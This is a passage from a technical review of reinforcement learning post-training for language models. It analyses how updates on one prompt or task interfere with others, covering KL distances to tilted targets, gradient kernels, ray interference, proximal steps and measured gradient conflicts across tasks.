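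Cheng and colleagues bounded the error in estimates of $\log Z$ by sampling 24 responses from Qwen3-1.7B on each of 16,254 mathematics prompts, with $\beta = 0.2$ and a reward of 0.1 for incorrect answers in the right format. On 37% of the prompts, at most one response was correct. The 95% bound on the error averaged 2.92 nats for those prompts, compared with 0.15 nats for prompts where all 24 responses were correct. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32 lowered the bound for the hard prompts only from 3.91 to 2.68 nats. Studies of interference on hard problems would therefore rely on the least reliable distance estimates.

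Brantley and colleagues also estimate $\beta \log Z(x)$, but their algorithm, A*-PO, uses it as the optimal value of each prompt, $V^*(x)$, and computes it before training from eight reference samples. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the reference policy's success rate is above some positive minimum on every prompt. The part of their error bound that comes from estimating $V^*$ shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

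Brantley and colleagues varied the number of samples per prompt from 1 to 32 for a model with 3 billion weights, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark began to level off at eight. Dropping every prompt on which all eight samples were wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy. This filtering is sensible for training, but it would exclude many of the hardest prompts from a study of distances.

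The loss in A*-PO doesn't measure the distance from a target either. The algorithm uses a much larger $\beta$ to estimate $V^*$ than to train, so zero loss at $p_0 = 0.2$ would require every correct response to become $e^{588}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, which no probability distribution allows. With the same $\beta$ for both, the required factor would be 5 and the loss could reach zero. Brantley and colleagues intend the mismatch to smooth the estimated values, which may help training, but it makes the remaining loss a poor measure of interference.

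### Residuals on stored responses

The regression by Cheng and colleagues uses a single $\beta$ and shrinks the squared residual

$$e(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

on stored responses. Averaged over new responses from the current policy, this residual is exactly the distance defined above. It also gives a less noisy way to compute the distance than estimating the success rate and the KL separately, because the residual is zero on every response once the policy reaches its target. Only the error in $\log Z$ then remains.

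Cheng and colleagues report absolute residuals for responses that earlier versions of the model wrote. They grouped these responses by age in training steps and split them at the median absolute residual. They then did separate training runs, each replaying only the high or the low half of one age group.

| Age of response | Half | Mean absolute residual | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 steps | Low | 1.53 nats | 87% |
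| 2–4 steps | High | 7.06 nats | 20% |
| 5–16 steps | Low | 2.18 nats | 63% |
| 5–16 steps | High | 8.43 nats | 51% |
| Over 16 steps | Low | 4.24 nats | 38% |
| Over 16 steps | High | 10.50 nats | 75% |

Among the oldest responses, most of those furthest from their targets were correct. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the model forgetting correct responses it used to produce. Replaying the old, high-residual responses gave an average accuracy of 45.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for sampling responses of all ages evenly and 43.7% for replaying the old, low-residual ones. These differences fit the interpretation, but they come from one random seed, and an absolute residual doesn't show whether a response has become too unlikely or too likely.

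These residuals can't be converted into KL divergences, since the responses come from older policies and each residual includes the error in $\log Z$. They can still reveal responses that the policy has made far too unlikely, which the distance mostly misses. Suppose the target splits its probability equally between two correct proofs, and the trained policy almost always writes the first, leaving the second $e^{10}$ times less likely than it should be. The distance is only 0.69 nats because the policy hardly ever samples the second proof, but a stored copy of that proof would have a residual of −10.

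Forgetting of this kind can also happen when a model trains on one prompt alone.

### Training without a penalty

Cheng and colleagues compared against four standard on-policy algorithms, all run without a KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tilted target becomes the reference policy conditioned on success. Incorrect responses get probability zero, and the probability of each correct response is divided by $p_0$. At $p_0 = 0.01$, a proof that the reference policy writes 0.2% of the time would appear 20% of the time under this target.

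The distance from this limit is infinite for any policy that still makes mistakes, however rarely, because the target gives those mistakes probability zero. A tiny positive $\beta$ doesn't help much. For small $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \approx \frac{1-p}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \log\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, the policy in the first example is about 499 nats from its target. Almost all of that distance comes from the error rate multiplied by 1,000.

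It is more informative to report the error rate and the distortion separately. The distortion among correct responses is easy to estimate from the trained policy's own correct samples:

$$D_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\ \text{correct}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - \log \frac{p}{p_0}.$$

Another option is to put the target first in the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ stays finite as long as the trained policy gives every correct response some probability, and it is sensitive to lost solutions. For the two proofs, it is 4.65 nats instead of 0.69. But estimating it requires correct responses from the reference policy, which are scarce on hard problems.

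One can also choose, for each prompt, the $\beta$ at which the target and the trained policy have the same success rate. This works if training has raised the success rate, but not to 1. In the first example this $\beta$ is 0.72, and the distance from the corresponding target is 0.077 nats, all of which is distortion.

None of these measures tells how well an unpenalized run met its own objective, which takes no account of distortion.

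### Why a policy misses its target

A policy can be far from a prompt's target because training stopped too early, because the network can't represent that target even on its own, or because other prompts pulled the weights elsewhere. Let $D_x(\pi)$ be the distance on prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{all}}$ the best shared policy for all prompts, and $\pi_{\text{alone}}$ the best policy that the same network can represent for $x$ by itself. Then

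$$D_x(\pi) = \underbrace{D_x(\pi) - D_x(\pi_{\text{all}})}_{\text{unfinished optimization}} + \underbrace{D_x(\pi_{\text{all}}) - D_x(\pi_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{conflict with other prompts}} + \underbrace{D_x(\pi_{\text{alone}})}_{\text{limits of the network}}.$$

The conflict term is never negative, because $\pi_{\text{alone}}$ is by definition the closest the network can get to the prompt's target. The optimization term can be negative, as in the earlier example with opposite rewards and 3:1 weights. There, prompt B starts 0.120 nats from its target and is 0.273 nats away at the optimum, so stopping early leaves B closer to its target.

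Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a trained policy, with separate terms for approximation, estimation of $Z$, finite sampling and optimization. The approximation term is the lowest error that one set of weights can reach on all prompts together, so it doesn't separate conflict between prompts from the network's limits on single prompts.

### Training on the prompt alone

The natural way to isolate the effect of other prompts is to take a copy of the reference model, train it on prompt $x$ alone with the same algorithm and a matched budget, and compare the two policies' distances. If the jointly trained policy is 0.123 nats from the target and the one trained alone is 0.03 nats away, 0.093 nats are due to training with the other prompts. Conveniently, $\log Z$ cancels:

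$$D_x(\pi_{\text{joint}}) - D_x(\pi_{\text{single}}) = \frac{J_x(\pi_{\text{single}}) - J_x(\pi_{\text{joint}})}{\beta},$$

where the subscripts now refer to the two trained policies, not to ideal optima. The comparison therefore needs no estimate of $p_0$ and avoids the main difficulty with hard prompts.

It is hard to choose a matching budget for the control. In the main run of Cheng and colleagues, the model being trained wrote only 16 new responses per prompt over the whole run, but about 260,000 in total. A control limited to 16 responses would learn very little, but one with 260,000 would get far more practice on the prompt than the main model did, and the difference in distance would partly reflect that. Running both controls would at least show how much the result depends on the budget.

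The comparison with the control also gives only the net effect of the other prompts, so help from some can hide harm from others. This help can be decisive on a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time. If the model trains on that problem alone, using GRPO with groups of eight, about 92% of the groups give no signal at the start because all eight responses are wrong. Joint training may first raise the success rate through other problems, and the comparison would then show no conflict for that prompt.

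The control also does not guarantee that optimization has finished, since two runs with the same learning rate may be at different stages. Results also vary with the random seed, so each run would have to be repeated several times. Most researchers cannot train separately on each of 16,000 prompts and would have to use a sample.

Cheng et al. and Brantley et al. trained on large pools of problems and didn't run this control. Other researchers have trained models on one problem, but a high success rate there doesn't show how far the model is from the target, since the model may have memorized a single solution.

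### How much of the change prompts can share

In the steering experiments by Cai and colleagues, a few fixed vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The full network can make far more flexible changes, so it can probably represent the higher success rates without much trouble. But this result concerns scores, and most of the distance in the example at the start of this section came from distortion. A policy could recover the whole gain in accuracy while remaining just as distorted.

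Recovery was high only when the required changes were similar across inputs. With teachers that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. When the student and teacher differed little, full training, LoRA and fixed vectors performed about equally well. When they differed more, full training did best and fixed vectors worst. Cai and colleagues explain this by the balance between a shift common to all contexts, which is all a fixed vector can supply, and the fluctuations around it.

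They also examined whether different subjects share a direction. They trained one teacher each for physics, chemistry, materials science and biology, extracted steering vectors from each, and compared the vectors' cosine similarities with how much training on one subject improved another. Across six source-target pairs, a linear fit to the similarities explained 91% of the variation in transfer. Six pairs is a small sample, and cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why physics might help chemistry more than the reverse. The comparison is also between whole subjects, and prompts within a subject may need very different changes.

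But a low similarity doesn't imply that two prompts need incompatible changes. Cai and colleagues trained a series of steering vectors for one set of science questions, forcing each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. A single shared vector also worked well in the lower and middle layers, even though the gradients from individual tokens there were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of about 0.019.

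## How an update on one prompt changes the others

Comparing joint with separate training gives the net effect of all other prompts over a whole run. The effect of a single small update can be calculated directly. Suppose training samples a response $y$ to prompt $x$ and moves the weights by $\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the change for any response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$:

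$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') = \eta\, A(x,y)\, K + O(\eta^2), \qquad K = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \big\rangle.$$

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, interpret $K$ as a measure of how similar two prompt-response pairs are for the model. With $\eta = 0.01$, $K = 5$ and an advantage of 1.73, the log-probability of $y'$ rises by about 0.087, which makes $y'$ 9% more likely. If $y$ was wrong, with an advantage of −0.58, $y'$ becomes about 3% less likely. Penalizing a wrong answer to one problem can therefore make a similar, correct answer to another problem less likely. In a batch, the effects of all the sampled responses add up.

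### The kernel for success rates

Barakat and colleagues use a similar expression for success rates. A small step along the gradient of $p(x)$ changes the success rate on $x'$ by $\eta\,\kappa(x,x')$, where

$$\kappa(x,x') = \langle \nabla p(x), \nabla p(x') \rangle = p(x)\,p(x')\;\mathbb{E}\big[K \mid y \text{ and } y' \text{ both correct}\big].$$

The average is over pairs of correct responses sampled from the current policy. The kernel can be zero even when individual correct responses become more or less likely, because these changes may cancel out. The update then changes the policy's distribution over responses to $x'$ without changing its success rate.

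The output layer of a network shows what determines the sign. Let $h_x$ be the vector of features that the network computes for prompt $x$, and suppose each response is a single token. For the weights of the output layer alone,

$$K = (h_x \cdot h_{x'})\;\big[(e_y - \pi_x)\cdot(e_{y'} - \pi_{x'})\big],$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi_x$ lists the probabilities of all tokens. One factor compares the prompts' features and the other compares the responses. With two possible answers at 50% each, the response factor is +0.5 if training favors the same answer on both prompts and −0.5 if it favors different ones. Prompts with similar features therefore help each other when they call for the same answer and harm each other when they call for different ones. If the features point in opposite directions, the signs reverse.

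If two algebra problems both call for a clearly marked final answer, training on either will probably help with both. A prompt that asks for only a number and one that asks for a full derivation may interfere if the network represents them similarly. *TraPO* (2025) argues that similar questions with correct answers activate overlapping sets of neurons and so have positive kernel values. This is plausible for problems solved by the same method, but prompts with similar wording can require different kinds of answer.

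Giving a network an input that identifies the task doesn't prevent interference unless the network uses it to separate the tasks' features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a room in one direction, then moved it to a room where it had to go the opposite way. The agent always received the room's number as input. A neural network that estimated the value of each action still lost its ability in the first room, while a linear model with separate features for each room kept it. Because the training was sequential, the network got no further practice in the first room that could have corrected the damage.

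Although $\kappa(x,x') = \kappa(x',x)$, the ratio of harm to benefit can depend on which prompt the step is for. A step for $x$ improves $x$ in proportion to $\|\nabla p(x)\|^2$. If $\kappa(x,x')$ is negative and its magnitude exceeds $\|\nabla p(x)\|^2$, the step harms $x'$ more than it helps $x$.

### When gradients differ in length

In the earlier example with conflicting gradients, training improved both prompts at every step because the gradients had the same length. Scaled to length 1, they are $(1, 0)$ for prompt A and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for prompt B, and their sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$, has a positive inner product with both.

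If A's gradient is three times as long, the sum becomes $(2.4, 0.8)$. Its inner product with B's gradient is $-1.44 + 0.64 = -0.8$, so the step now worsens performance on B. In general, when two gradients have cosine $-c$, the step worsens performance on the prompt with the shorter gradient if the longer gradient is more than $1/c$ times as long. This threshold is only 1.67 at a cosine of −0.6, but 50 at a cosine of −0.02.

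Weak conflicts can still add up over a batch. If prompt B's gradient has a cosine of −0.02 with each of 100 other prompts' gradients, all of the same norm, their combined effect on B is −2, compared with +1 from B's own gradient.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes that conflict is most damaging when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the objectives are strongly curved. Curvature matters because it makes the linear prediction too optimistic. For a step of 0.1 times $(2.4, 0.8)$, the linear formula predicts a gain of 0.72 for A and a loss of 0.08 for B. If both objectives have a second derivative of −10 in every direction, each prompt loses another 0.32. A then gains 0.40 and B loses 0.40, so the net gain is zero instead of the predicted 0.64.

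In reinforcement learning, the length of a prompt's gradient depends on how often the model solves the prompt. For a prompt with two possible answers and a logit $\theta \cdot f_x$, the gradient of the success rate $p$ has length $p(1-p)\,\|f_x\|$. If two prompts have features of equal length, one solved 50% of the time has a gradient about 25 times as long as one solved 1% of the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which reduces this ratio to about 5 for large groups.

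### Ray interference

The difference in gradient length can reinforce itself because the model generates its own training data. The model produces many rewarded responses to a prompt it often solves, and learning from these may lower its success rate on a conflicting prompt, which then yields even fewer rewarded responses. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed this feedback in *Ray Interference* using a contextual bandit, where an agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward.

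Their simplest case has two contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and the other choices earn nothing. Each context has its own weights, but the contexts share a bias toward one action or the other. Writing $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the success rates, the policy and its gradients are

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3),$$
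$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0, 1, -1),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The shared bias $\theta_3$ gives the gradients a cosine of −0.5 everywhere, although the model can succeed in both contexts simply by using $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

Let $u_i = J_i(1-J_i)$. In the limit of small steps along the total gradient,

$$\dot{J}_1 = u_1(2u_1 - u_2), \qquad \dot{J}_2 = u_2(2u_2 - u_1).$$

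Success in context 1 falls whenever $u_2 > 2u_1$. This matches the rule above, which gives a length ratio of 2 for a cosine of −0.5. Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all because only one context improves there.

Suppose training starts with success rates of 5% in context 1 and 15% in context 2. Under the equations, context 1 falls to about 0.65% while context 2 rises to nearly 99%. Context 1 cannot recover before then because $u_2$ is too large. From the start of training, context 1 takes more than 30 times as long as context 2 to reach 50%. If both contexts instead start at 10%, the same average, both reach 50% in less than a tenth of the time context 1 needed. In the unbalanced run, the average success rate plateaus near 50% for most of training.

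The plateaus lie near the saddle points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where progress stops in both contexts. The only stable end point is $(1, 1)$, so in this model ray interference delays learning without preventing it. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of starting points near $(0, 0)$ lie in a winner-take-all region, if the starting points are spread evenly by angle around $(0, 0)$. Of their simulated trajectories that started from an average success rate of 10%, about half crossed a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary.

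In typical runs with eight contexts and eight actions, the learner learned about three contexts before reaching a plateau and then the rest one at a time. The plateaus grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the last contexts are suppressed longest and so start from very low success rates. Each new context may also have to be learned in directions that don't reduce performance on the earlier ones.

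### The comparison with supervised learning

Schaul and colleagues then trained the same model to imitate the correct action. The gradients keep their cosine of −0.5, but the plateaus disappear. Supervised learning follows the gradient of $\log J_i$ instead of $J_i$, which removes a factor of $J_i$ from the update, so a context with little success has a strong gradient. The equation for context 1 becomes

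$$\dot{J}_1 = J_1(1-J_1)(1 - 2J_1 + J_2).$$

This is negative only when $J_1 > (1+J_2)/2$. Interference can therefore temporarily reduce success only in the context with the higher success rate. When the success rates start at 5% and 15%, both rise, and the logit of the weaker context rises faster.

The missing factor has a large effect even with a single prompt. An example is a prompt with two possible answers, a feature vector of length 1 and an initial success rate of 0.01%, where training time is the number of steps times the learning rate.

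| Training signal | Speed at which the logit rises | Time to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the expected reward | $p(1-p)$ | about 10,000 |
| The same with GRPO's division, very large groups | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | about 200 |
| Supervised learning on the correct answer | $1-p$ | about 10 |

Most of the advantage in the middle row disappears when groups are small. With eight responses per group, fewer than one group in a thousand would initially contain a correct response, and the division would speed up learning by a factor of only about 2.6. Supervised learning avoids this delay because someone supplies the correct answer, but it can still plateau. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep linear networks learned one component of a supervised task at a time.

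Plateaus become much rarer when either each context has its own weights or the training data come from uniformly random actions instead of the agent's policy. Using random actions for even 10% of the data provides some signal to learn from in a context where the agent's policy never succeeds. Wider and deeper networks did not qualitatively change the result, which again suggests that limited capacity is not the main problem.

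The bandit resembles RLVR in that the model learns from its own responses, but it leaves out a source of positive interference. When Schaul and colleagues added actions that were wrong in every context, learning became easier for the same initial success rates, because all contexts benefited from avoiding those actions. This could be important in language models, because most strings of tokens are bad responses to every prompt. Developers can also keep sampling prompts that the model fails on, whereas an agent in a game may stop visiting the situations where it does badly. But Schaul and colleagues warn that choosing tasks by recent learning progress would strengthen the winner-take-all effect. Nguyen and colleagues claim that RLVR produces this effect in language models, but the bandit alone can't establish that.

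### A case where the weaker prompt never recovers

In the bandit, the weaker context eventually recovers. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, construct a case in which it does not. Two equally frequent prompts each allow two answers, and the same answer is correct on both. The success rate on prompt $m$ is $p_m = \sigma(u_m \cdot \theta)$, with feature vectors

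$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{5}(1, 1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{5}(1, -4).$$

Training starts from $\theta_0 = (-\Delta, \Delta)$, where $\Delta = \log\frac{1-p_{\text{init}}}{p_{\text{init}}}$ and $p_{\text{init}}$ is at most 1/64. The initial success rates are 50% on prompt 1 and $p_{\text{init}}$ on prompt 2. The same weights can solve both prompts. At $\theta = (c, 0)$, both logits equal $c/5$, so both success rates approach 1 as $c$ grows.

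Following the gradient of the average success rate in very small steps leads instead to success rates of $(1, 0)$. With $d_m = p_m(1-p_m)$, the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ change at the rates

$$\dot{z}_1 = \frac{2d_1 - 3d_2}{50}, \qquad \dot{z}_2 = \frac{-3d_1 + 17d_2}{50}.$$

At the start, $d_1 = 0.25$ and $d_2 \approx 0.015$ if $p_{\text{init}} = 1/64$, so prompt 1's logit rises and prompt 2's falls. Prompt 1's contribution to the update lowers prompt 2's logit by 3 units for every 2 units it raises prompt 1's. As a result, prompt 2's gradient shrinks faster than prompt 1's and always stays smaller. Bai and colleagues prove that the sum of the logits keeps falling, so the average success rate never exceeds 50%.

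This outcome requires the two prompts' features to differ in length. If the lengths were equal, as in the bandit, an update for one prompt could not change the other prompt's logit more than its own, and the sum of the logits could not fall.

Bai and colleagues compare this path with repeated proximal steps. Each step maximizes the usual penalized objective with the current policy as the reference, and the solution becomes the next reference. For a 0/1 reward, each step's target adds exactly $1/\beta$ to the logit of success on every prompt, however rarely the model solves it. The weight change $(5, 0)/\beta$ does this for both prompts. With $\beta = 1$ and $p_{\text{init}} = 1/64$, five steps raise the success rates to 99.3% and 70.2%, and further steps bring both toward 1.

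The paths differ because they measure the size of an update differently. Gradient ascent looks for the greatest increase in average reward for a small movement of the weights, and in this example that means improving prompt 1 at prompt 2's expense. A proximal step penalizes changes in the policy. The objective's gradient contains the factor

$$1 - \beta\,(z_m - z_{k,m}),$$

where $z_{k,m}$ is the logit under the current reference. The factor reaches zero once prompt 1's logit has risen by $1/\beta$, after which prompt 1 stops pushing the weights in that direction. The approximation by Gopalan and colleagues, which multiplies the reward gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix, gives the same weight change of $(5, 0)/\beta$ here. That agrees with a suggestion by Schaul and colleagues that such a natural gradient might reduce ray interference.

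The benefit requires solving each proximal problem exactly or nearly exactly. At the start of a round, the policy equals its reference, so the penalty has zero gradient. One small gradient step then goes in the same direction as ordinary reward training and lowers prompt 2's success rate. A developer who takes only a few steps before replacing the reference may therefore see little of the benefit.

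Bai and colleagues also compared a practical version of their method with GRPO on fresh responses, using Qwen3-1.7B and eight mathematics benchmarks. They took one optimizer step per batch, turned off GRPO's clipping and replaced the proximal reference every 50 updates. The two methods had comparable overall accuracy, averaged over three seeds. The practical method did better in all seven comparisons that involved reused or outdated responses, by up to 2.58 percentage points, but those results also depended on how well each method corrects for old data. These scores don't measure whether the method protected individual prompts from interference, so the construction proves that the problem can occur, but there is no direct evidence of how often it does.

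### Larger steps, Adam and clipping

The influence formula ignores terms of order $\eta^2$. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) treats them as negligible because developers usually choose small learning rates. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the error in the log-probability of a response by a constant times the squared length of the weight change, so doubling the change can quadruple the error. The formula can therefore fail over thousands of updates even if it works well for one. The kernel also changes with the weights. *TraPO* uses a theory of very wide networks to justify treating it as roughly constant, which is a strong assumption for a whole training run.

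Adam, the optimizer that Bai and colleagues used, divides each coordinate of a running average of gradients by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size, so its first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount. The sum $(2.4, 0.8)$ from the earlier example becomes a step along $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with B's gradient is +0.2, so B improves instead of getting worse. Adam can also make a helpful update harmful. If A's gradient is $(3, 1)$ and B's is $(1, -2)$, their inner product is +1, but a first Adam step for A alone moves the weights along $(1, 1)$ and harms B. Later steps also carry over gradients from earlier batches, so the model's answers to a prompt may change because of prompts used several updates ago.

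Clipping in effect sets the advantage in the formula to zero for some tokens. In the version that Bai and colleagues used, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as under the reference policy for that round, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, when all these ratios are 1, but it can affect later updates that reuse the batch. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the ratios vary most for low-probability tokens, so those tokens are the most likely to be clipped. If the correct solutions to a hard problem contain such tokens, clipping may remove part of the signal that would have offset interference from easier problems.

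## Gradients measured between prompts and tasks

The kernel predicts harm or help from the angle between two gradients and their lengths. Several groups have measured these in language models, and their results seem to contradict each other. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that reinforcement learning on different tasks moves the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Other researchers found frequent conflict between tasks, while some found individual prompts whose gradients nearly coincide.

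### Weight changes on four reasoning tasks

Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, separately on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. They did this with GRPO and again with SFT, using rank-64 LoRA for both, and compared the total weight changes.

The parameter changes from GRPO on different tasks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001. For SFT, the cosines had absolute values of about 0.1 to 1, and the changes for some pairs of tasks, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. The GRPO changes were also far smaller, with an average norm of about 0.03, compared with 7.4 for SFT. GRPO changed only about 20% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, while SFT changed 93% by more than that amount.

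Zhu and colleagues attribute the near-zero cosines partly to these small, sparse changes, but a cosine doesn't depend on the size of the changes, and this degree of sparsity isn't enough to bring it near zero. If two runs each changed a random 20% of the parameters, all by the same positive amount, their cosine would still be 0.2. With random signs, it would fall to chance level, which is about 0.0003 for 10 million parameters and 0.00003 for 1.5 billion. The reported value is no larger than that, so the GRPO changes are as unrelated as random directions.

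They also compared scores across tasks, where the score of a response is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, before any weighting by its advantage. With 200 samples per task, scores from different tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.001 in reinforcement learning and 0.1 in SFT.

The comparison with SFT is imperfect because the SFT runs used about three times the learning rate and mostly different data, which were solutions written by stronger models. Learning to write like those models may be a change common to all four tasks. A large positive cosine also indicates agreement rather than conflict, at least for small steps.

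### The argument from zero-sum advantages

Zhu and colleagues explain the contrast by the way GRPO computes advantages. Let $s_k$ be the score of response $k$ in a group of $G$, and $\bar{s}$ the group's mean score. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the gradient for one prompt is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat{A}_k\, s_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat{A}_k\,(s_k - \bar{s}).$$

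Whatever the scores in a group have in common drops out. SFT has no such weighting and keeps the common part. From this they derive a bound on the expected inner product between the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle\,\big| \le V_i V_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \|s_k - \bar{s}\|^2\Big] \le V_i^2 \ \text{ on task } i.$$

The corresponding bound for SFT is $M_i M_j$, where $M_i^2$ bounds the average squared length of the full score. Zhu and colleagues measured lengths of about 0.01 for the differences $s_k - \bar{s}$ and 7.1 for the SFT scores, so the bounds are roughly 0.0001 and 50, respectively.

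The algebra is correct, but it limits the inner product, not the cosine. The same steps show that the average squared length of $g_i$ is at most $V_i^2$. The product $V_i V_j$ is therefore just the largest magnitude the inner product could have for two gradients of the permitted lengths, reached when they point in the same or exactly opposite directions. If both gradients have length 0.01 and their cosine is −1, the inner product is −0.0001, which satisfies the bound. A small step for task $i$ would then harm task $j$ as much as it helped task $i$.

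A smaller $V$ reduces both the harm and the benefit. Raising the learning rate to compensate restores both, and Adam largely compensates automatically.

Subtracting the mean score also has less effect than the argument implies. When responses are sampled from the policy itself, the expected score is zero on every prompt, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one, so the common part $\bar{s}$ is only sampling noise. Without the division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group's mean reward multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, or 0.94 for the groups of 16 that Zhu and colleagues used. The subtraction makes the gradient estimate less noisy but doesn't change the angle between two tasks' expected gradients.

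The scores they measured have a large common part, since the differences $s_k - \bar{s}$ were only about a tenth as long as the scores. One possible reason is that they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. Scores average to zero only if tokens are sampled with the same probabilities used to compute the scores.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues bound the cosine between gradients from different tasks. They assume that every score is the sum of a direction $\mu$, which all tasks share, and a much shorter remainder. Because the advantages sum to zero, $\mu$ cancels, and the cosine is at most about $\gamma G$, where $G$ is the group size and $\gamma$ is the largest cosine between remainders from different tasks. With groups of 16, guaranteeing a cosine below 0.01 requires $\gamma$ below about 0.0006. The result that gradients are nearly perpendicular therefore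 depends on the assumption that remainders from different tasks are nearly perpendicular.

The paper's data conflict with its assumption of a shared direction. If the remainders were a tenth as long as $\mu$, scores from different tasks would have cosines of at least 0.65 before any weighting by advantages. The measured cosine in reinforcement learning was about 0.001, so there was hardly any shared direction for the advantages to remove.

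Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks interfere. Their example is logic games such as Sudoku and mazes, whose scores overlapped with those of mathematics and code in a two-dimensional plot. Combining the game model's weight changes with those of the mathematics or code model lowered accuracy on the tasks involved by 3.3% to 6.0%. They propose using such plots to decide which tasks to train in parallel, but overlap in a plot doesn't show whether an update for one task would help or harm the other.

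They also raised the sampling temperature for the mathematics run from 0.4 to 0.8, which increased $V$. The mathematics model kept improving, but after they merged it with the models for the other tasks, its accuracy peaked at a temperature of about 0.65. One would expect this if a larger $V$ permits more raw interference, but it is not evidence about the angle.

### Unequal gradient lengths

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured gradient lengths in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion weights with GRPO, sampling every task equally often. One task mix contained code, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), questions about financial reports, and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The other contained three sets of mathematics problems, from basic arithmetic to competition level.

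On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length for code was up to 15 times that for MATH, so the gradient was up to 3.9 times as long. In the second mix, the squared length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times those for the harder sets, so the gradient was up to 5.7 times as long.

When one task's gradient is 5.7 times as long as another's, a step along their sum harms the task with the shorter gradient if the cosine between them is below about −0.18. Wu and colleagues did not measure angles, so their results don't establish that this happened. If the gradients were perpendicular, the imbalance would do no direct harm, but the arithmetic task would in effect train at 5.7 times the learning rate of the other tasks.

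Long gradients would be less of a concern if the tasks that produced them also learned faster. Wu and colleagues defined a task's learning gain at a given step as its average training reward over a window after that step, minus the average over an equal window before it. Code had the longest gradients in the first mix but among the lowest gains. Arithmetic had the lowest gains in the second half of its run, while its gradients remained the longest. These gains were measured during joint training, so interference from the other tasks may have reduced some of them.

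They then sampled tasks with longer gradients more often. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 percentage points.

None of the usual training statistics explained the differences in gradient size between tasks. Within a task, gradients were larger when advantages were larger, but tasks with similar advantages had gradients of very different sizes. Prompt length did not explain the differences either. Arithmetic and the financial questions both had large gradients, although arithmetic had the shortest prompts, averaging 105 tokens, and the financial questions had the longest, averaging 1,162.

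Wu and colleagues suggest that curvature differs between tasks. For an objective $-\tfrac{c}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, where $c$ sets the curvature, the squared gradient is $2c$ times the remaining room for improvement. A task with 33 times the curvature of another therefore has 33 times the squared gradient when both have the same room for improvement.

To save computation, the gradient measurements cover only the last attention block. On Qwen2.5-3B, a check of the first and middle blocks found that the same tasks had the largest gradients, with more variation from step to step.

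### Mathematics against chat

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reports of conflict in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat together. The mathematics reward checked the final answer, and a separate reward model scored the chat responses. Each batch had 64 prompts, on average half from each domain, with eight responses per prompt.

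On the Llama model, the gradients for mathematics and chat often conflicted during training and also differed in length. On the Qwen model, the cosine between gradients followed different patterns across modules, such as attention and feed-forward layers.

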